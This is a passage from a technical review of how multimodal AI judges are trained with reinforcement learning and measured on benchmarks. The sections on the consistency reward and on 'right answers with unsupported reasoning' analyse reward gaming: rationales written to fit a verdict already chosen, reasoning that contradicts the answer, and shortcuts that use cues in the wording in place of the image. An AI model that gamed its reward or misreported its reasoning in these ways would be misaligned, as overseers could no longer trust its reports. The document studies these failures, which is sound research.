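To connect the two parts, Zhang and colleagues use the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a checker. It reads each output and decides whether the verdict agrees with the rationale. The combined reward is

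reward = Result × (1 + 0.5 × Consistency) + 0.5 × Format,

where each term is 1 or 0.

| Output | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, consistent rationale | 1 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Right verdict, rationale favours the other answer | 1 × (1 + 0) + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong verdict, well formatted | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because the formula multiplies consistency by the result, a wrong verdict gets no reward for consistency. If the three rewards were added instead, a consistent wrong verdict would get 1.0, and training might favor consistency over correctness.

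The formula still rewards a correct verdict that contradicts the rationale more than a wrong verdict that agrees with it. If the rationale favours A but B is right with probability p, the expected reward is 0.5 + p for choosing B and 2 − 1.5p for choosing A. Contradicting the rationale therefore gives the higher expected reward when p is above 0.6, compared with 0.5 if there were no consistency term. Writing a rationale that favours B and then choosing B would give a higher reward still. The checker cannot distinguish a rationale that led to the verdict from one written to fit a verdict the model had already chosen.

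Zhang and colleagues don't report how often mismatches occurred before or after the change. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this kind of reward in *Faithful GRPO*. They trained vision-language models to answer spatial questions about images, rather than to judge answers. With rewards only for the answer and the format, 26.1% of outputs had reasoning that contradicted the answer. Adding a consistency term, much as R1-Reward does, and a reward for accurately marking image regions cut that to 4.2%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 65.0% compared with 65.2%.

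A stricter formula, which gave a right answer no credit unless the reasoning was consistent, did worse. It left 19.6% of outputs inconsistent and lowered accuracy to 63.5%. Kancheti and colleagues attribute this to combining rewards before standardising them, but the gentler formula also combined them first, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The proposed method standardises each reward separately and increases the weight on consistency whenever consistency falls below a target. With a constraint on consistency alone, only 0.5% of outputs were inconsistent, and accuracy rose to 66.2%.

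### R1-Reward's training data and ablations

R1-Reward's dataset has about 200,000 preference pairs. A little over half are human-labelled pairs from MM-RLHF, and 100,000 come from four other collections. GPT-4o wrote a rationale for each pair, with up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. The model first learned to imitate these rationales, then trained by reinforcement learning on only the pairs where GPT-4o's first attempt had failed, including those where all three had.

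Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs because the two answers tend to be closer in quality. But the number of attempts is a rough measure of difficulty. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most probable next word, so a second attempt should look much like the first. The filter therefore mostly separates pairs where GPT-4o's verdict matches the label from pairs where it doesn't.

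Some of those disagreements must be labelling errors, as with UnifiedReward-Think's selection of misjudged cases. But on these pairs, the judge can't earn the reward by copying the answer GPT-4o would give first.

The ablations use VL-RewardBench. The first two rows in the table are other designs that the team trained on the same pairs. GPT-4o supplied the critiques for the second design.

| Version | General (%) | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) | Overall (%) |
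|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 56.7 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 56.4 |
| Critique-then-score model | 61.0 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o's rationales only | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| StableReinforce without pre-clip | 62.1 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| StableReinforce without the advantage filter | 63.4 | 77.5 | 62.4 | 69.0 |
| Full StableReinforce | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |

Reinforcement learning with both pre-clip and the advantage filter added 7.1 points to the judge's score after imitation training. The gain was 2.6 points without pre-clip and 4.2 without the advantage filter, though either fix alone was enough to prevent a collapse. So discarding rare errors did more good than harm overall, at least on this benchmark.

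Most of the improvement was again in the hallucination category, where accuracy rose by 13.4 points, compared with 3.9 on general instructions and 4.8 on reasoning. After training with StableReinforce, the judge's responses were about 15% shorter than the base model's, so the improvement did not come from writing more.

The table has no row for the consistency reward. Zhang and colleagues say only that removing it caused so much hallucination that they couldn't get stable results. That suggests the reward was important, but we can't tell how much accuracy it added.

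### Whether a right verdict validates its rationale

R1-Reward's result reward checks the verdict against the label, and its consistency reward checks the verdict against the rationale, but neither checks the rationale against the image. For the train pair, a judge could write "both answers count the cars correctly, but B describes the scene more vividly", choose B, and receive the full reward of 2.0.

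A judge that writes its rationale without using the image, then gives the verdict the rationale supports, chooses correctly between two options about half the time. It earns 2.0 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, or 1.25 on average. If a judge that reads the image carefully is right 90% of the time, it earns 1.85 on average. Training therefore favours careful reading overall, even though lucky guesses also earn the full reward.

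The margin is much smaller when the text gives clues. If a cue in the wording predicts the label 80% of the time, relying on it earns 1.70 on average, only 0.15 less than careful reading.

*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, the paper on UnifiedReward-Think, acknowledges that models often write a plausible chain of reasoning and then reach the conclusion by a shortcut. It argues that its design largely solves this problem because the verdict comes from the summed scores, so checking the final answer "implicitly validates the reasoning trajectory".

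The rewards don't depend on whether the judge adds up its scores correctly or chooses the response with the higher total, though a reader can check both. If the judge gave A a total of 25 and B a total of 22 but chose B, it would still earn full marks as long as B was correct. The judge follows its totals because it learned to do so from examples. A few lines of code could add up the scores and require the verdict to match the higher total.

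A judge that always picks the answer with the higher total can still make up the scores. In one of the paper's examples, about a video of a lion dance, the two answers get three scores each, 8 + 9 + 8 = 25 and 9 + 10 + 9 = 28. If each score is a whole number from 1 to 10, the six scores can be combined in a million ways. B has the higher total in 472,374 of them, and for the train pair each of these would earn the full reward. The verdict rules out about half the combinations but doesn't show which of the rest describes the photograph.

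A more careful version of the defence is that, over thousands of pairs, scores unrelated to the answers' quality will often give wrong verdicts, and training will make them less common. This is true, and it's a good reason to expect some improvement in the reasoning. But training reinforces any scores that predict the label, however the judge arrives at them. When a cue in the wording and the image point to the same answer, a judge earns the same reward whether it uses the cue or examines the image. The rewards differ only on pairs where the cue and the image point to different answers, so the strength of the defence depends on how many such pairs the training data contains.

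Some pairs of responses can't test whether the judge read the image correctly. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a table shows how often members of a science club went to the zoo. The question asks how many went fewer than two times, and both responses correctly add 14 and 5 to get 19. R1-Reward first misunderstands the question, then rereads it and also gets 19. It prefers the second response because the explanation is more detailed. Since both responses give the same answer, R1-Reward's own calculation doesn't affect its choice, and a judge that had misread the table could have reached the same verdict for the same reason.

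### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

Several papers from 2026 measured how often right answers come with reasoning that doesn't support them. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained the same base model as R1-Reward to answer questions about images, rewarding only right answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. But the share of answers that were right even though the reasoning pointed to a different answer or failed to justify them rose from 1.7% to 6.2%. If those answers aren't counted as right, accuracy was 47.3% before training and 47.4% after.

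In one example, the model derives X = −11 but gives 10 as its final answer. On multiple-choice questions, which resemble pairwise verdicts, the typical failure was to reason to one option and then answer with the letter of another.

The text-only model that Jia and colleagues used to detect these cases sometimes raised false alarms when the options appeared only in the image. The same flaw affected the measurement before training, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. When the team trained on text-only arithmetic problems instead, the rate of right but inconsistent answers fell from 1.9% to 1.2%, so training doesn't always increase it.

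Kancheti and colleagues found a larger effect on spatial questions. Over 1,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of outputs with contradictory reasoning increased from 7.4% to 26.1%. They also had a strong vision-language model check each sentence of the reasoning against the image, and about 27% of the visual claims were wrong.

The two measurements can give opposite results. Kancheti and colleagues' consistency checker receives only text, and by design it passes reasoning that misreads the image as long as the answer follows from it. In the train example, "there are six cars, so A is better" counts as consistent whether or not the train has six cars.

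The best method in *Prioritizing the Best* has the same limitation. It ranks the right answers to each question by the quality of their reasoning and rewards the better ones, which raised accuracy without the inconsistent cases to 54.7%. The ranking model receives no image. A related method scores each answer separately and instructs the scoring model not to penalise claims that could plausibly come from the image, so an invented but plausible car count would go unpenalised.

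*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study in which a model trained with reinforcement learning answered a question incorrectly with the image and correctly without it. One example can't show how common this is, but it shows that a model can answer correctly without using the image.

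All these models were solving problems. The closest evidence on judges is text-only. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human experts who had labelled the same pairs of responses. In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the right response. o3 found that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the winner for its emoji and for a heading that claimed to respect the limit. o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four points, and o3-mini's matched none.

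Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with GRPO, rewarding only the verdict. The share of the experts' reasons that it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its own reasons in which it praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they multiplied the verdict reward by a reward for matching the experts' reasons, the first share rose to 37% and the second fell to 0.05%. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

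The team calls right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model hides its aims to get through training, and these results give no evidence of that. The measure can also miss a judge's good reason if the experts didn't write it down.

*Judging the Justification* avoids that weakness by scoring rationales without reference to human ones. Sun and colleagues ask whether a rationale's claims are supported, cover the important differences, and are enough to justify the verdict. Their method, DeCert, then trains the judge to prefer better rationales, even when every sampled verdict was right.

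Those cases bear directly on the defence of UnifiedReward-Think. If a right verdict validated its rationale, a judge would learn little from ranking rationales that all end in the right verdict. Yet when Sun and colleagues added pairs of such rationales to training based on verdicts alone, the share of test pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. Some of that gain could come from the extra training pairs alone.

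Sun and colleagues also tested whether rationales respond to evidence. They changed an important point in one response from each of 1,000 pairs, much as if Answer A's "six cars" became "four cars", and checked whether the new rationales still made criticisms that no longer applied. For a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, DeCert cut the share of rationales that repeated an outdated claim from 34.0% to 11.1%. They caution that even a rationale that responds to such edits may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

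## How much written reasoning adds to accuracy

Training a judge with rationales may improve its verdicts even when it gives them without writing a rationale first. Writing a rationale for a particular pair may also improve the verdict on that pair, but this takes extra compute every time the judge is used, whereas the training is done once.

### The same judge with and without a rationale

*UnifiedReward-Think* can give its verdict with or without written reasoning. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reports results for both on VL-RewardBench, where overall accuracy counts every pair equally.

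| Judge | General (%) | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, the base model | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 67.5 |
| UnifiedReward after GRPO on bare verdicts | 77.8 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, verdict only | 77.9 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, with a rationale | 78.1 | 72.7 | 66.0 | 73.8 |

The trained judge scores 6.3 points higher than its base model with written reasoning and 5.6 points higher without it. The reasoning therefore adds 0.7 points, or about nine pairs. On three tests with generated images and videos, the difference was also 0.6 or 0.7 points.

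Writing a rationale helped most with hallucination (2.2 points) and hardly at all with reasoning (0.6). One might expect the opposite, since written working seems most useful for multi-step problems. Perhaps a rationale makes the judge check an answer's claims one at a time, as a person would to catch a miscounted train car. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the model had trained on outputs with rationales, so a verdict alone was no longer its usual format.

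The developers credit the 5.6 points to "implicit reasoning" that the model picked up in training, but the extra labelled pairs could have had the same effect without any rationales. GRPO on bare verdicts, which was meant to rule this out, reached only 69.0%. However, that version also skipped the cold start and rejection sampling, so the comparison isn't matched. In the full pipeline, accuracy was already 72.1% before GRPO, which then added 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 on bare verdicts.

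A fairer control would first fine-tune the base model on correct verdicts for the same pairs, without rationales. The bare-verdict result also contains an error, because overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points even though no category rises by more than 1.3.

### Asking an untrained model to think

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of R1-Reward, with and without a prompt to think before answering. This base model had no training as a judge. They also trained two versions of it with GRPO. They rewarded one only for putting its thinking and answer in the right format. For the other, LLaVA-Critic-R1, 90% of the reward came from choosing the labelled response and 10% from the format.

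| Version | Judging: VL-RewardBench (%) | Judging: MM-RLHF (%) | Answering: perception (%) | Answering: image reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50.7 | 71.8 | 67.7 | 42.1 |
| Prompt to think | 52.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 43.2 |
| GRPO on format only | 55.6 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 61.5 | 74.7 | 70.2 | 45.8 |

The perception column averages six benchmarks. The paper's own average is lower because it also counts a seventh score, about 3.8 on a much shorter scale, as if it were a percentage.

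Prompting the judge to think added an average of 0.7 points across the two judging benchmarks, the same as the rationale added in UnifiedReward-Think. Training on the format added another 0.6, and rewarding correct choices added 5.5. So the judge improved mainly by learning which responses are better. But it wrote out its reasoning throughout, and the paper has no test of the trained judge without it.

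Training the model to imitate GPT's written reasoning improved its accuracy only slightly. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on GPT-written critiques, its average judging score rose from 61.3% to 62.5% at best. Adding reinforcement learning after this step raised the score to 67.5%, slightly below the 68.1% that LLaVA-Critic-R1 reached without that fine-tuning.

When the untrained model answered questions itself, thinking first lowered its score by 1.3 points on perception and raised it by 1.1 on image reasoning. Its score rose by 3.2 points on MMMU, a test of subject knowledge, but fell by 1.6 on V*, a test of visual search. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) also found that reasoning does the most harm on vision-heavy tasks. This pattern doesn't fully hold for judging, since UnifiedReward-Think's rationales improved its judgments more on hallucination than on reasoning.

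### Voting over several rationales

Zhang and colleagues had R1-Reward write 15 judgments of each pair and took the majority verdict, which raised its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.9% to 76.5%. The gain was 8.9 points on reasoning, 3.4 on hallucination and 2.5 on general instructions. On the small MM-RLHF test, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 86.5%, a difference of ten pairs out of 170. On Multimodal RewardBench, overall accuracy rose only from 82.2% to 83.3%, and accuracy on mathematics fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

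These gains from voting depend on the judge writing out its reasoning. If it gives only a verdict, repeated sampling mostly returns the answer to which it already assigns the higher probability, so voting adds no new information. When it writes a rationale each time, a calculation error in one sample may not recur in the next, which could explain why reasoning tasks gained the most.

Most of R1-Reward's errors recur when it judges the same pair again. If each verdict had an independent 72% chance of being right, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 97% of the time, but the actual figure is 76.5%.

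Zhang and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the 15 verdicts was right. This "any correct" figure came close to 100%, and they took it as a sign that R1-Reward could potentially classify every pair correctly. But there are only two possible verdicts. A coin flipped 15 times for each pair would give at least one right verdict with probability

1 − (1/2)^15 = 32,767/32,768, or about 99.997%.

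Even a judge that was right only 20% of the time would have a 96.5% chance (1 − 0.8^15) of being right at least once in 15 independent attempts. This measure is more informative for problems with many possible answers, where a guess is unlikely to be right.

Voting doesn't help every judge. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked judges to compare responses on several criteria, such as logic and visual grounding, and counted a pair as correct only if every verdict was right. Voting raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 32.8% to 37.1% on open-ended answers and from 53.2% to 57.9% on reasoning problems. GPT-4o made similar gains, but results for other models were inconsistent.

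### Comparing answers without writing anything

R1-Reward beat a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs by 15.5 points. Written reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because R1-Reward was given both responses together while the scalar model scored each one separately. Zhang and colleagues think direct comparison is the main reason even their imitation-trained model did better than the scalar one.

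A model can compare responses without writing. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, put the image, the question and all the candidate answers into one sequence, with a marker between answers. The model reads the sequence once. A small network then converts the internal state at the last token of each answer into a score. Training minimises

loss = −log( exp(r_best) / Σ exp(r_i) ),

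where r_best is the score of the best answer and the sum runs over all the answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. For the train pair, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, adding a third answer that scores 0.2 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.55.

Each answer's score can draw on the answers before it but not those after it. In the train example, if A comes first, B's score can reflect A's count of six cars, but A's score can't reflect B's count of four. The team shuffled the answers during training to keep the model from favouring answers in a particular position.

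To measure how much comparing answers helps, Yang and colleagues trained the same models on the same 73,000 examples to score answers either together or separately. For Molmo2-4B, an open vision-language model, scoring them together raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8%. Qwen3-VL-4B's average rose only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and separate scoring did better on three of the four image benchmarks. Scoring answers together can therefore explain a large accuracy gap between two judges, but it doesn't always help.

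The team trained the final Molmo2 version on 436,000 examples. On the two new MR²Bench tests in the table, a judge must pick the best of four answers.

| Benchmark | Single-pass model, 4B (%) | R1-Reward, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (macro) | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.2 | 82.2 |
| MM-RLHF | 92.4 | 80.6 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | 66.3 | 61.2 |
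| MR²Bench-Video | 50.7 | 44.9 |
| Average | 71.2 | 66.5 |

A judge can be accurate without writing out its reasoning. But the two models also differ in base model and training data, and the data have a large effect. With only 73,000 examples, the single-pass model scored 62.1% on VL-RewardBench, 20 points below the final version.

MR²Bench-Image has 80 questions each on visual question answering, reasoning and safety. R1-Reward led on reasoning, with 65.0% against 55.0%, and trailed on visual question answering, with 43.8% against 56.2%. These gaps amount to only eight and ten questions, so they are weak evidence that written reasoning helps with multi-step problems and hurts visual perception. InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, which outputs only a number, also scored 65.0% on reasoning.

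R1-Reward's results in *Multi-Crit* are also unclear. For reasoning problems, Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses were right or both were wrong, so a judge had to assess the quality of the reasoning. R1-Reward averaged 54.5% across the criteria, while the base model it was trained from averaged 55.3%.

Yang and colleagues also used their reward model to train a policy with GRPO, on 50,000 open-ended prompts with four answers each. The policy's win rate on WildVision rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 92.4 to 97.0. With a reward model that scored answers separately, WildVision reached only 55.8% and LLaVA-Bench fell to 91.6. Reward from the single-pass model rose steadily during training, while reward from the model that scored answers separately was unstable. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks. The team didn't train a policy with a reasoning judge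 for comparison.

### Training on written analysis, then giving only a score

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, kept the writing but confined it to training. Their model, JRM, judges edited images rather than answers about images. It learns to rank edits and to write critiques of them, using the same internal representation for both. The training loss is

L = (1 − α) × L_rank + α × L_language,

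where L_rank penalises wrong rankings, L_language penalises departures from critiques written by GPT-5, and α is 0.7. When JRM judges an edit, it skips the critique and outputs only scores for instruction following and visual quality.

The team tested different kinds of training text on the same 200,000 examples. MMRB2 in the table is Multimodal RewardBench 2.

| Training text | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
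|---|---|---|
| None, ranking only | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques shuffled among examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without seeing the human score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written to explain the human score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Critiques added 5.9 points of accuracy on EditReward-Bench and 4.1 on MMRB2. Plain captions gave about half that gain, so much of the benefit comes from learning to describe the images. Shuffled critiques greatly reduced accuracy, which shows that not just any extra text helps. The critiques also pass on GPT-5's knowledge of what makes a good edit, so the gain doesn't come purely from learning to reason.

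EditScore-8B, which uses the same base model as JRM and writes out its evaluation, scored 69.0% and 57.0%, but it was trained on different data. A cleaner test would have JRM write a critique and then score the edit with that critique in view, but Yang, Long and colleagues don't report one.

JRM also worked better as a reward than the ranking-only version, which lacks the critiques. Training OmniGen2, an image editor, with JRM raised its score on GEdit-Bench from 6.42 to 7.42, compared with 7.24 for the ranking-only version. On ImageEdit-Bench, the score rose from 3.44 to 3.94 with JRM and to 3.67 with the ranking-only version. JRM's average gains over three runs were 0.95 on GEdit-Bench and 0.48 on ImageEdit-Bench, which shows that the result is stable, though two more benchmarks of the same kind would be more convincing than repeated runs.

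### The cost of reasoning judges

UnifiedReward takes about three times as long when it writes even a brief rationale, and pairwise judging multiplies that time. For a GRPO group of eight answers, comparing every pair once takes 28 rationales per prompt, or 420 with 15 votes on each pair, while the single-pass model processes the eight answers once.

R1-Reward, which was trained only on pairs, can't avoid this by choosing among all the answers at once. When Yang and colleagues gave it four answers together instead of six separate pairs, its accuracy on MR²Bench-Image dropped from 58.8% to 40.0%. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways, with 87.1% on pairs and 87.5% on all four.

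Among judges that don't write any text, scoring answers together is also faster than scoring them separately. With four answers, it cut the time per question by about half for images and to as little as 1/3.9 for videos. Video frames make up most of the input, and the single-pass model processes them only once. Yang, Long and colleagues give no timings for JRM, but when judging, it does the same computation as an ordinary discriminative model.

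The drawback of this saving is that the single-pass model gives no reasons a person could check. JRM can write a critique on request, but the critique doesn't affect the score.

### Whether judging and problem-solving improve together

Training LLaVA-Critic-R1 to judge also made it better at answering questions. Its average score across all the benchmarks, including the two for judging, was 3.1 points higher than the base model's when answering directly. Wang and colleagues report the relative increase, 5.7%.

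Judging and problem-solving both improved for about the first 200 training steps. After that, judging fluctuated, while problem-solving peaked around step 350 and then declined. Wang and colleagues see the early correlation as evidence that better judging leads to better answers, but any two skills that improve during the same training run will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

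Training a model to solve problems can make it a worse judge. ThinkLite-VL-7B, which has the same base model but learned to solve problems, averaged 57.2% on judging, below the base model's 61.3%. Further training on problems also lowered LLaVA-Critic-R1's judging average from 68.1% to 62.9% and barely changed its answers. Learning to judge, however, seems to help with solving problems. When the team instead trained ThinkLite-VL-7B to judge, its judging average rose to 64.9% and its average on the other benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 57.5%.

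In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong and colleagues tested three models that had become better at visual reasoning through GRPO. They found the models less able to recognise when one response was better than another on one criterion but worse on a different one.

A model that can both answer questions and judge answers can choose among its own answers. Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 write 128 answers to each question and compare them in a knockout tournament, which takes 127 judgements. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 54.9% for a single answer to 64.0%. Taking the most common answer gave 58.3%, and using the untrained base model as the judge gave 59.4%.

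At least one of the 128 answers was right for 93.9% of questions, and the team concludes that the judge is still far from optimal. But the figure overstates how much a better judge could gain, because some of those answers were right by chance. On a question with four options, 128 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

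## How judging accuracy is measured, and current scores

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by giving it an image, a question and two answers, and counting how often it picks the answer labelled better. The score depends on how they chose the pairs, who labelled them and how they average the results.

### How the tests choose and label their pairs

VL-RewardBench, published in November 2024, has 1,250 pairs: 183 on general instructions, 749 on hallucination and 318 on reasoning. The first two groups came from existing preference datasets, filtered to keep only difficult pairs. Four small vision-language models judged each pair three times, and the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong by majority vote were kept. Human checkers then removed pairs with wrong labels, poor images or answers that differed only in style, which left 932.

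The reasoning pairs did not go through this filter. Commercial models answered questions from the MMMU-Pro and MathVerse benchmarks, and the developers paired answers of nearly equal length. GPT-4o drafted the labels and people checked them. The labels favor a correct answer over an incorrect one and, if both are correct, the answer with more complete reasoning.

The filter explains why weak judges score far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models, got 19.1% on hallucination but 51.1% on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. Ordinary pairs are also much easier. Google's Gemini models scored above 95% when the developers sampled pairs at random with the same mix of tasks.

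Multimodal RewardBench, published by Yasunaga and colleagues in February 2025, relies on expert labels rather than a difficulty filter. It has 5,211 pairs of answers in six domains: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Three annotators judged whether each open-ended answer was correct and which answer in the pair was better. These pairs went into the correctness domain if only one answer was correct, and into the preference domain otherwise.

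For knowledge and mathematics questions, the team took a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so that style would reveal little about which was right. Experts then read the reasoning behind the right answers and rejected about 40% of those answers because the reasoning was flawed, a check that few training sets for judges include.

The safety and visual question answering domains, which make up 42% of the test, contain only short answers. Each visual question answering pair consists of the correct option and a wrong one, so the judge only has to answer a two-option question. In about half of the safety pairs, the question is something like whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the preferred answer is always "unclear", so a judge could get all of these right by always choosing it.

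The MM-RLHF test is much smaller, with 170 pairs covering multiple-choice questions, long and short answers, safety and video. Judging by the published percentages, these pairs come from only 46 questions. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 4,000 pairs, according to *MJ1* (2026), a paper on a judge of that name. They are split equally between text-to-image generation, image editing, conversations that mix text and images, and visual reasoning, which means much of the test concerns generated images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for not examining how reliably judges behave. Newer tests alter the image or the answer to expose biases.

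### Overall accuracy, macro accuracy and Acc+

Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that a judge gets right, and macro accuracy is the unweighted average of its accuracy in each category. The MM-RLHF test also uses Acc+, the share of questions on which a judge gets every pair right.

Suppose a test has three questions about describing images and one about reasoning. Each question has three answers, which the judge compares in three pairs. The judge gets one pair wrong on each description question and every pair right on the reasoning question. Its overall accuracy is 9/12 = 75%, its macro accuracy is (6/9 + 3/3)/2 = 83%, and its Acc+ is 1/4 = 25%. If all three errors were on the same description question, Acc+ would be 75% and the other two scores would not change.

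The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On VL-RewardBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro has an overall accuracy of 67.2% and a macro accuracy of 62.5%, while Zang and colleagues report 65.8% and 70.0% for their model, InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward. Their model leads on macro accuracy because it does very well on general instructions, which are only 15% of the pairs but count for a third of the macro score.

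Acc+ can also reverse rankings. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists MM-RLHF test results for UnifiedReward-Think and Skywork-VL-Reward, a discriminative model. The percentages correspond to 134 correct pairs for UnifiedReward-Think and 120 for Skywork-VL-Reward, but UnifiedReward-Think passed only 25 of the 46 questions, while Skywork-VL-Reward passed 27.

One likely reason is that scoring each answer separately always produces a consistent ranking. A pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case at least one verdict must be wrong. Still, a gap of two questions is too small to conclude much about these two models.

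### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table shows results on VL-RewardBench. Figures marked "computed" follow from the published category scores and the category sizes.

| Date | Judge | Overall (%) | Macro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| January 2025 | IXC-2.5-Reward, 7B | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| May 2025 | R1-Reward, 7B | 77.2 (computed) | 71.4 |
| March 2026 | MSRL, 8B | 76.8 (computed) | 75.9 |
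| March 2026 | M-Judger, 8B | 80.8 | not given |
| April 2026 | VL-MDR, 7B | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5, prompted | 81.3 | 77.4 (computed) |
| 2026 | Single-pass model, 4B | not given | 82.2 |

Several of the strongest trained judges of 2026 give their verdicts without any written reasoning. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, M-Judger, which was trained with DAPO. Another, VL-MDR (Chen, Huang and colleagues), scores an answer on the three dimensions most relevant to the question, such as counting or object location, and combines the scores.

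On Multimodal RewardBench, the best prompted models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72.0% in February 2025. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported 82.2% for R1-Reward. The newer trained models in the table score lower, with MSRL at 80.5%, the single-pass model at 73.2% and VL-MDR at 69.0%.

Recent scores for frontier models come from different tests. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 81.3% on VL-RewardBench, averaged over 25 languages. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, MJ1 scored 77.0%, above Gemini 3 Pro. On preference tests for generated images, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 73.9% to 84.8% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67.8% to 77.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so these scores probably understate what the best prompted judges can do now.

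### Figures that don't add up

Published scores for the same model differ between papers. Zang and colleagues report 65.8% overall and 70.0% macro accuracy for IXC-2.5-Reward, while *Learning What Matters* reports 66.2% and 68.6%. Both pairs of figures are internally consistent, so the two teams must have obtained different verdicts from the model. The difference is small, but IXC-2.5-Reward ranks above Skywork-VL-Reward, which has a macro accuracy of 68.8%, only on Zang and colleagues' macro figure.

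Other differences between papers are much larger. *Learning What Matters* reports an overall accuracy of 31.9% on VL-RewardBench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of R1-Reward, while the paper on LLaVA-Critic-R1 reports 50.7%. A newly trained judge therefore seems to improve much more if its developers compare it with the lower score.

Some overall figures don't follow from the category scores. Given R1-Reward's scores on general instructions, hallucination and reasoning, and the published category sizes, its overall accuracy should be

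(183 × 63.84 + 749 × 85.71 + 318 × 64.78) / 1,250 = 77.2%.

Zhang and colleagues report 71.9%, close to the macro accuracy of 71.4%. Their ablations have the same problem. Recomputing the ablation scores in this way raises the gain from reinforcement learning after imitation training from 7.1 points to 9.8.

The correction also changes how much written reasoning seems to help UnifiedReward-Think. Its category scores imply an overall accuracy of 71.8% with a rationale and 70.3% without one, compared with the reported 73.8% and 73.1%. The rationale would then add 1.5 points instead of 0.7, still far less than the 7.7 points the trained model gained over its base model without writing a rationale.

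Papers have repeated at least one faulty row of scores. The R1-Reward paper and *Learning What Matters* both list LLaVA-Critic's category scores as 54.6%, 38.3% and 59.1%, and its macro accuracy as 44.0%. Macro accuracy is the mean of the category scores, which here is 50.7%.

Yasunaga and colleagues left 500 safety pairs about hateful memes out of the public release of Multimodal RewardBench because of a restrictive licence. These pairs were hard, with a best score of 60.6%, so omitting them raises most judges' averages. Zhang and colleagues report no scores for these pairs, and their overall figure weights seven columns equally instead of weighting every pair equally.

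This barely affects the comparison with R1-Reward. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 71.9%, almost the same as in the original paper. If every released pair counts equally, Gemini scores 73.4% and R1-Reward stays at 82.2%. Chen, Yao and colleagues also left out the remaining safety pairs because the right answer is always "unclear". R1-Reward averages 80.1% without those pairs, on which it had scored 99.6%.

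### When the label is a matter of preference

On VL-RewardBench, GPT-5 scores 87.7% on reasoning and 83.6% on hallucination, but only 60.9% on general instructions. IXC-2.5-Reward, a much smaller model, does better on general instructions (84.7%) than on reasoning (62.9%).

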